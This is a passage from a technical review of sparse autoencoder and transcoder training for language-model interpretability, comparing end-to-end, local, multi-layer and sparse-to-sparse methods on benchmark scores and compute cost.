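Karvonen measured how much fine-tuning changes each feature's weights, using the cosine similarity between the weights before and after. The decoder changed more than the encoder in the TopK SAEs of both sizes (16,000 and 65,000 features) and in the larger ReLU SAE. The encoder changed more in the smaller ReLU SAE, which Karvonen had not expected. The pattern in the TopK SAEs fits the finding that adjusting only the SAE's output achieves much of the improvement. Existing feature labels are probably at the greatest risk of becoming inaccurate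 in the smaller ReLU SAE, because the encoder determines when a feature activates.

This analysis can't show whether fine-tuning reaches the second group. It covers only features between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so it would miss a small number that rotated a lot. Cosine similarity also ignores changes in length, including a simple correction for the way ReLU SAEs shrink their activations. It would be more useful to measure the distance from each fine-tuned feature to the nearest feature of an e2e+downstream SAE, before and after the final stage.

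### Similar scores from less data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares local SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. One ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B recovered 99.3% of the model's performance after 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million, where 0% is the performance with the activations replaced by zeros. That SAE had well over a thousand features active per token, which makes a high score easy, but other SAEs also came close to their references by 25 to 50 million tokens.

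The features took much longer to settle. The table gives the percentage of features that the shorter runs shared with the reference, under the same strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features instead of the number on each token.

| Training tokens, Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
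| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Dropping the 0.7 threshold and requiring only that the two pairings agree raises the BatchTopK figures to between 67% and 83%, but this rule is too lenient. In one ReLU example, it paired a feature for medical topics in the 5-million-token SAE with a feature for mathematical expressions and code in the reference.

Even two full-length runs wouldn't match completely if their seeds differed, so 100% is the wrong benchmark for these numbers. The shorter runs may also have matched better because they began with the same random weights as the full-length runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights differed.

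The warning also applies to the 2024 sample sweep, because loss and the number of alive features don't show whether the shorter and longer local runs found the same features.

### The SAEBench results

Tests on labelled concepts are another way to compare SAEs with the same loss. Karvonen used the suite from *SAEBench* (2025), a project that Karvonen co-led. Five of its tests matter here:

- Sparse probing finds the single feature that best predicts a labelled property of a text, such as its language, and measures how accurate it is.
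- RAVEL edits features to change one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, and checks that related facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased examples, such as texts in which every doctor is a man, and measures how much of the bias disappears with the features for the unwanted concept.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features for one class, such as one profession, and checks that this harms the classifier for that class and no other.
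- Feature absorption looks for general features that fail to activate because a more specific one has taken over, as when a feature for words starting with L is silent on "lion". The test uses a first-letter spelling task, as *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes.

Karvonen scored two sets of SAEs. The first was the TopK SAEs from the 500-million-token comparison. Those trained fully end-to-end did notably worse on several tests despite a similar loss. The second was finished local SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, scored before and after fine-tuning.

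| Test | Full end-to-end TopK SAE, compared with the others | ReLU SAE after fine-tuning | TopK SAE after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | – | Better | Small, inconsistent changes |
| RAVEL | Worse | Better | Slightly worse |
| SCR | Worse | Worse | Slightly better |
| TPP | Worse | Worse | Slightly better |
| Feature absorption | Worse | – | – |

Karvonen suggests two reasons why fine-tuning changed the ReLU SAEs more. These SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately before fine-tuning, and the shrinkage caused by their sparsity penalty may have led them to learn less faithful features. Either problem would leave more for KL training to correct.

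The TopK results are harder to interpret because fine-tuning improved SCR and TPP for the finished SAEs but modestly lowered both scores in the 500-million-token comparison. The improvement for the finished SAEs was larger when Karvonen removed the best number of features for each SAE instead of the standard 20.

Both changes may mean little. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) recommends against using SCR or TPP at all. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell during ordinary training, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin also built artificial activations from known features, so that trained SAEs could be compared with a perfect one. When the tests removed 10 features, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the perfect SAE, and TPP scores had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true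 ones.

RAVEL and sparse probing did better, with some reservations. The difference between two SAEs exceeds the test's noise at about 0.004 on RAVEL's disentanglement score and 0.035 on single-feature probing. When Chanin compared four similar SAE designs, a different one scored highest on single-feature probing for each of three training seeds. RAVEL has no equivalent of the artificial test because it needs a real language model. The audit did not cover feature absorption.

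Without SCR and TPP, the results look less mixed. Fine-tuning improved the ReLU SAEs on both remaining tests, RAVEL and feature absorption, but slightly worsened the TopK SAEs' RAVEL scores. The full end-to-end SAEs still did worse on both tests, so their low scores can't all be due to bad tests.

### Why end-to-end training scored lower

Karvonen suspects that unshuffled batches, in which all the tokens come from one text, cause the gap. But the local SAEs in the same comparison were trained on the same unshuffled texts, in the same order and with the same batch size. Correlated batches can therefore explain the gap only if they harm end-to-end training more than local training. This is possible, since a KL gradient also depends on later tokens in the same text, but it needs separate evidence.

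Scores barely differed between batches of 2 and 32 texts, but that comparison covered only fine-tuning. Using batches of 32 also reduced the number of SAE updates from 12,200 to about 760, which could have offset any benefit from more varied batches.

Karvonen also raises the possibility that the tests favor tidy features over the ones the model uses. If the model's own features are entangled, an SAE that captures them faithfully will score badly on tests built around distinct human concepts. Feature absorption is a plausible example. The first letter of a word rarely helps predict the next word, so training on the model's output does little to make an SAE keep a clean feature for that letter.

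Kaneko and colleagues found some support for this view. On Gemma-2-2B, steering with e2e SAEs raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 0.471, compared with 0.331 for ordinary local SAEs, at the same overall change in the model's output. Removing the most active features also changed the output more for e2e SAEs than for SAEs trained only on reconstruction. The removal test is partly circular, as comparisons of loss are. Steering is less circular, but it adjusts many features at once, so unlike single-feature probing, it doesn't penalise an SAE for spreading a concept over several features. An SAE could therefore do well at steering but badly at single-feature probing, or the reverse.

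The seed results are a problem for this explanation. If plain e2e SAEs recovered the features the model uses, two trained with different seeds should find roughly the same ones, but in the 2024 results they didn't. Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs may be more stable because their loss included reconstruction error, but the paper doesn't compare them across seeds.

Another possible explanation is that these end-to-end SAEs were undertuned or undertrained. If so, better settings would raise the scores without any change to the batches or the tests.

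An experiment that needs fairly little compute could separate the first two explanations. A batch of 1,024 tokens can hold eight 128-token excerpts from different texts instead of one long text. Training local and end-to-end SAEs on both kinds of batch, with the same number of updates and the learning rate tuned for each, would change the variety of the data with almost no extra compute. With the mixed excerpts, the gap on RAVEL and feature absorption should shrink if correlated batches cause it, and stay about the same if the tests are biased towards tidy features.

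Even if the gap persisted, it would not prove that the end-to-end features are more faithful, so the same SAEs would also need steering and removal tests. At present, the steering and removal results come from one set of SAEs and the SAEBench scores from another. Repeating each run with several seeds would allow the most demanding test, which is whether the features that distinguish an end-to-end SAE from a local one both have a large effect on the model's output and reappear across seeds.

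## Training several layers together, 2024 to 2026

Researchers who trace circuits usually need SAEs at many layers, and training each one end to end separately repeats a lot of work. Braun and colleagues listed training SAEs at several layers concurrently last among their ways to save time, but they mentioned it only briefly and reported no timing. They trained each SAE in the paper separately, although their library, *e2e_sae*, can attach several SAEs to one model. In a forum reply, they said they expected big gains from training layers together but warned that some ways of doing it could make the model's computation follow a different path than usual.

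SAEs at several layers can be trained together in two main ways, separate insertion and joint insertion. In both, the original model runs once on each batch, and every SAE uses the resulting activations and predictions. With separate insertion, each SAE then gets its own second pass, in which it is the only SAE in the model. With joint insertion, a single second pass runs through all the SAEs in turn, and one KL divergence at the output trains them all. The warning about unusual paths matters most for joint insertion.

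### The compute each method saves

With separate insertion, each SAE gets the same gradient as it would if it trained alone on the same text, so the saving doesn't change what it learns or reduce its quality. Joint insertion saves much more, but it trains the SAEs on a different problem.

Let $F$ be the cost of one forward pass through the whole model, $F_l$ the cost of the part after layer $l$, and $S$ the cost of training one SAE. For $n$ SAEs at layers $l_1 < \dots < l_n$, the cost per token is

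$$C_{\text{alone}} = \sum_i \left(F + 2F_{l_i} + S\right),$$

$$C_{\text{separate}} = F + \sum_i \left(2F_{l_i} + S\right),$$

$$C_{\text{joint}} = F + 2F_{l_1} + nS + \tfrac{n-1}{5}\,S .$$

The last term is there because the gradient has to pass back through the later SAEs to reach the earlier ones. That adds one matrix multiplication to the five that training an SAE already takes.

The table applies these formulas to the basic count used for the GPT-2 small timings, where one unit is a forward pass through one block of the model. The last column is for local SAEs that share one partial forward pass.

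| SAEs | e2e, each alone | e2e, separate insertion | e2e, joint insertion | Local, shared pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layers 2, 6 and 10, dictionary ratio 60 | 196 | 161 | 133 | 85 |
| GPT-2 small, all 12 layers, ratio 60 | 796 | 604 | 407 | 311 |
| GPT-2 small, all 12 layers, ratio 16 | 576 | 384 | 147 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all 26 layers, ratio 16 | 2,111 | 1,271 | 270 | 167 |

For three SAEs with the wide dictionaries of 2024, separate insertion saves 18% and joint insertion saves 32%. For a full set on Gemma-2-2B, the savings are 40% and 87%, because the language model accounts for most of the compute there. End-to-end training with joint insertion would take 1.6 times as much compute as local training, compared with nearly 13 times when each e2e SAE trains alone.

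These estimates don't include computing the KL loss, which joint insertion does once per batch and separate insertion does once per SAE. The real gap between them is therefore probably wider, especially with Gemma's large vocabulary.

Memory limits both methods in practice. Training with the usual Adam optimiser in 32-bit precision stores four numbers per weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. For 26 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a dictionary ratio of 16, this takes about 71 GB. An A100 has at most 80 GB, which must also hold the language model and its activations.

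EleutherAI's training library, documented in *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, can assign the SAEs for different layers to different GPUs. This works well for local SAEs because they don't interact. If the SAEs were inserted jointly, the GPUs would have to pass activations and gradients to one another on every batch.

### Errors that compound

Joint insertion is difficult because errors build up from layer to layer. For small errors, the KL divergence is roughly quadratic in the error. Errors in unrelated directions would therefore give about the sum of their separate KL divergences, while $n$ equal errors in the same direction would give $n$ times that sum. A local SAE is also trained only on clean activations, so its own error grows when an earlier SAE distorts its input.

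Chen and colleagues inserted seven SAEs at once into Llama-3.1-8B and measured a cross-entropy loss of 7.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 2,500 for the correct token. Adapting the model with LoRA reduced the loss to 2.78, a probability of about 1 in 16.

The original model's loss is presumably lower still, so the seven SAEs together added more than 5 to it, an average of over 0.7 each. In the experiments described earlier, a single local SAE often added between 0.1 and 0.2. Those experiments used other models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the SAEs' errors compounded.

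Transcoders have the same difficulty. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's (MLP's) output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) trained one for each MLP of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that had been fine-tuned to predict cell types. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders at once raised the validation loss from 2.48 to 4.63. Removing the MLPs raised it to 12.67, so the transcoders had learned a good deal but still made the model much worse. Some of the increase may come from weak individual transcoders, since each was trained on only 60 million tokens.

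Performance depends on which layers are replaced as well as how many. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model stayed close to its original performance when transcoders replaced only the last few MLPs. Performance fell when the replacements cascaded through every layer and token, which the paper interprets as evidence that the early processing of image patches is hard to replace.

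Kaneko and colleagues report that errors compound much less. On GPT-2 Large, ordinary transcoders gave an average output KL divergence of 0.075 when inserted one at a time and 0.137 when inserted at every layer. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose by 11.8%, an increase of only 0.11 in the loss.

This result is hard to reconcile with the others. In 2024, one e2e SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 small increased the loss by more than all 36 of these transcoders did together. Kaneko and colleagues caution that their numbers describe the starting point for steering experiments, "not the fidelity of a recursive chain of transcoders", so the errors may not have accumulated as they would if all the transcoders were inserted together.

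### Joint end-to-end training has no direct test

No published experiment seems to have jointly trained SAEs at several layers of a frozen model using a loss on the model's output. EleutherAI's library supports this with an experimental option that trains on cross-entropy loss or KL divergence. The example command for this option covers every attention layer and MLP in GPT-2, but the documentation gives no timings or results.

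*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained a pair of SAEs on a frozen model, one on the input of an MLP and the other on its output. An extra loss term encouraged each output feature to depend on only a few input features. Each SAE read and reconstructed the model's real activations, so neither received the other's errors.

The experiment therefore doesn't test joint insertion, where each SAE would receive activations that the earlier ones had distorted. On Pythia-70M, training a pair took 72 minutes, slightly longer than training two ordinary SAEs separately at 33 minutes each.

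In two other cases, the model's own weights trained at the same time:

- Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks at every layer and trained them end to end, which is the closest precedent for joint insertion.
- The forum post *sae regularization produces more interpretable models* describes a four-layer model of Shakespeare's text that trained alongside SAEs placed before and after every block. The post calls the damage from replacing activations at every layer the "compound cross-entropy loss increase", and by that measure the resulting features seemed better suited to circuit analysis. However, the SAEs learned by reconstruction, and training never inserted them into the model.

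Neither case tells us whether SAEs can learn to work together while the model stays fixed.

Chen and colleagues trained their adapters by passing gradients from the output back through a model with all seven SAEs inserted. The adapters removed most of the damage, so the gradients carried useful information even though the model started out badly broken. This is encouraging, but those SAEs had already finished training. With randomly initialized SAEs at every layer, almost no information about the text would reach the output at first, so the early gradients would be close to useless.

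A more promising plan would be to train all the SAEs locally and then insert them together for a short final fine-tuning stage, like the one in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*. On Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning all 26 SAEs this way would take about an eighth of the compute of fine-tuning them separately. That could make it practical to fine-tune a whole public collection, which McDougall and colleagues did not attempt.

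SAEs that train together could also depend on one another. An early SAE might distort its output in a way a later SAE learns to undo, and both would then work badly alone. A reconstruction term at each layer would discourage this by keeping each SAE's output close to the original activations. The simplest check would be to insert each SAE alone after joint training and see whether it still preserves the model's predictions.

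### Multi-layer models in Gemma Scope 2

Training on reconstruction avoids compounding because every encoder can read clean activations. Most work on training several layers together has used this approach.

The simplest approach is to train one SAE on every layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) did this with residual-stream vectors, treating each vector as a separate example. The SAE's reconstruction error and effect on the model's loss were comparable to those of single-layer SAEs. Kaneko and colleagues had less success with a related design that shares the encoder but gives each layer its own decoder. On every model, this design had the highest output KL divergence of the eight methods they compared.

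Some designs let one feature span several layers. A 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE variant that reads from and writes to several layers. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies the same idea to MLPs. Each of its features reads the input of one MLP and helps predict the output of that MLP and all later ones.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) become very large because they need a separate decoder for each pair of layers they connect. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a training library, gives an example with 48 features per layer for each dimension of the residual stream. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, such a CLT has about 27.4 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the language model.

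For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on four layers of each Gemma 3 model and CLTs on every layer of the two smallest models. They made this feasible in three ways.

The first was sparse kernels, code that skips multiplications by zero. Their CLTs have a target of 50 or 150 active features out of at least 256,000, so the decoder only needs to look up those features' directions. Computation then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. Similar code would speed up the SAE's part of an end-to-end run but not the passes through the language model, so it would raise the overhead ratio, as a smaller dictionary does.

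The number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers, so they also split the decoder weights across many devices. They split the data as little as possible, because devices that work on different data have to keep combining their gradients.

The third saving came from starting with SAEs or transcoders already trained on single layers. Simply joining them produced many duplicate features, because neighbouring layers often represent the same concept. So McDougall and colleagues went through the layers from first to last, and whenever they picked a feature, they ruled out the most similar feature in each later layer. They measured similarity by the dot product between the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction, which reflects how strongly the earlier feature would activate the later one.

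The combined model started with too many active features, so the target for L0 began high and fell over 50,000 steps, or about 205 million tokens. Normalising each layer's activations separately also helped keep training stable.

They report that starting this way shortened training, because single-layer models train and parallelise more efficiently than a randomly initialised multi-layer model. They don't report training hours, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

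The decoder directions of one crosscoder stayed fairly similar to their starting values throughout training. McDougall and colleagues read this as a sign that single-layer features are good approximations to suitable crosscoder features. It could also mean that training settled near its starting point without finding a better solution. Comparing it with a randomly initialised crosscoder would help distinguish between these explanations.

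All of this is reconstruction training, as is the training of the CLTs in *CLT-Forge* and in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), whose losses sum the squared errors in every MLP's output. None of these losses requires a backward pass through the language model. Gemma Scope 2 therefore shows that local SAEs are a practical starting point for training many layers together, but it doesn't show that this approach works for end-to-end training.

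### Sparse-to-sparse feature learning

In November 2026, Kaneko and colleagues proposed sparse-to-sparse feature learning (S2S), which uses information about the model's output without sending gradients through the whole model. The features at each layer learn to predict the features at the next, and only the last layer trains on the output itself.

Each layer $t$ gets a transcoder that reads the residual stream $h^{(t)}$ before the layer, keeps the K largest features and predicts the residual stream $\hat h^{(t+1)}$ after it. Training has two phases:

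1. All the transcoders learn to predict the next layer's activations by squared error, with K = 64. The exception is the last one, which trains on the KL divergence at the output.
2. K drops to 32, and the transcoders train one at a time from the last layer to the first. The last transcoder keeps the KL loss. Every other one passes its prediction through the next layer's encoder, which is now frozen, and compares the resulting features with the real ones.

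The loss in the second phase is

$$L^{(t)} = \lVert \hat z^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $z^{(t+1)}$ comes from the model's real activations and $\hat z^{(t+1)}$ from the prediction. The gradient passes through one encoder and one decoder, and never through a block of the language model. Every transcoder reads real activations, so errors don't compound during training.

This loss is related to the KL divergence. Suppose the prediction has a small error $\delta$ that leaves the same 32 features active. Then

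$$L^{(t)} = \delta^\top W_A^\top W_A\, \delta ,$$

where $W_A$ contains the encoder rows for those 32 features. The KL divergence has the same form for small errors, with the sensitivity matrix $G$ in place of $W_A^\top W_A$. S2S therefore penalises an error according to how strongly the next layer's active features respond to it. In GPT-2 Large the residual stream has 1,280 dimensions, so on any one token the loss ignores small errors in at least 1,248 of them.

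This only helps if the next layer's features respond to the right things, which is why training runs from the last layer to the first. Kaneko and colleagues tested the order on all eight of their models. On GPT-2 Large, steering with the finished features improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 0.498 with the backward order, 0.400 with the forward order and 0.360 with a random order. Without the first phase, the improvement fell to 0.320.

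To check whether the gain came only from the additional training, they also ran a control with the same number of updates that kept predicting the next layer's activations in the second phase. Its output KL divergence was 0.068, compared with 0.046 for S2S, so the new target contributed to the gain.

### Training times in 2026

Kaneko and colleagues timed S2S against three other methods on a single A100. Each ratio in brackets is relative to the local SAE on the same model.

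| Method | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local SAE | 2.1h | 4.8h | 8.2h |
| e2e SAE | 8.4h (4.0) | 24.8h (5.2) | 50.0h (6.1) |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 6.2h (3.0) | 18.2h (3.8) | 34.4h (4.2) |
| S2S, both phases | 3.2h (1.5) | 7.1h (1.5) | 12.3h (1.5) |

S2S took 62% less time than e2e training on GPT-2 Large and 75% less on Gemma-2-2B. As the models grow, S2S continues to take about 1.5 times as long as local training, while the ratio for e2e training keeps rising.

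The appendix that gives these times doesn't specify whether they cover one layer or all of them, but a rough calculation suggests that the local SAE time covers one. An A100 can do at most about 156 trillion multiplications a second in 16-bit precision. At that speed, by the basic count, training local SAEs at all 36 layers of GPT-2 Large on a billion tokens would take 9.6 hours, or 2.9 hours with ideal sparse kernels. Both are longer than the reported 2.1 hours. Training one SAE at the middle layer would take 0.9 hours at full speed, so 2.1 hours is realistic for a single SAE. The e2e time also fits a single SAE, at a similar fraction of full speed.

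The times for the other two methods are harder to interpret because both involve every layer. A CLT for GPT-2 Large with 16 features per layer for each residual stream dimension would have about 18 billion weights. Training it would need well over 100 GB of memory even in 16-bit precision, more than one A100 has.

It is also unclear why S2S takes 1.5 times as long as local training. If the 3.2 hours cover all 36 layers, they leave too little time for the second phase, because the first phase alone should take at least as long as training 36 local SAEs on shared activations. If they cover one layer, the second phase should add only about 3% to the training time, since each layer of GPT-2 Large gets just 27.8 million tokens in that phase.

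A larger run also suggests that the S2S times don't cover the whole model. Training S2S on Mistral-7B took 28.6 hours on eight A100s, or 229 GPU-hours. That is 19 times as many as for Gemma-2-2B, though Mistral-7B is less than three times as large.

If the times are per layer, training SAEs for all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B would take about 1,300 hours with e2e SAEs trained one by one, roughly 780 with separate insertion, and at most 320 with S2S. S2S would take less time if the layers share forward passes.

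For a single layer, an e2e SAE could take less time to train than S2S, because it can train at any layer on its own, whereas S2S has to train every later layer first. Reaching the middle of Gemma-2-2B with S2S would mean training 13 transcoders, which could take up to 160 hours, compared with 50 for one e2e SAE. S2S is therefore most attractive to someone who wants features throughout the model.

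### How S2S compares with e2e SAEs

Kaneko and colleagues replaced the activations after one layer at a time and averaged the resulting output KL divergence over all layers. Across the eight models, S2S averaged 0.048 and the e2e SAEs averaged 0.052. For comparison, skipping a layer gave 0.208.

The e2e SAE did better than S2S on Pythia-410M (0.053 versus 0.056). S2S was statistically significantly better than every other method on only three of the eight models. On this measure, S2S appears to roughly match e2e training.

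S2S has a clearer lead in a test that removes the most active features and measures how much the output changes. The average change was 0.216 for S2S and 0.185 for e2e SAEs, although the e2e SAE had the larger effect on Pythia-160M (0.179, compared with 0.168). S2S also gave the best steering results in 15 of 16 comparisons. The e2e SAE was slightly better in the other one, sentiment steering on Pythia-160M.

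S2S does surprisingly well on KL divergence, given that it seems to have two disadvantages. Only its last layer is trained on KL divergence. Its transcoders also take as input the activations from before the layer, one token at a time, so they lack the information that the layer's attention brings in from other tokens. An e2e SAE takes as input the activations from after the layer and only has to reproduce what matters.

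One possible explanation is that the e2e SAEs were undertrained. They were trained for one pass over the billion tokens, while S2S was trained for two, and plain e2e SAEs in the 2024 sweep were still improving at the largest number of samples. Kaneko and colleagues gave an e2e SAE on GPT-2 Large a second pass, but they don't report its effect on KL divergence, so it doesn't settle the question.

S2S features correspond much more closely from one layer to the next than e2e features do. The method largely trains for this, so a preliminary check of the features' meaning is more informative. One language model described 50 features from each method, along with each feature's strongest partner in the next layer, and another judged whether the two descriptions referred to the same concept. They did for 72% of the S2S pairs and 48% of the e2e pairs, compared with 2% of randomly matched S2S pairs.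 S2S may therefore be the better choice for tracing a concept through several layers, even where it doesn't train faster.
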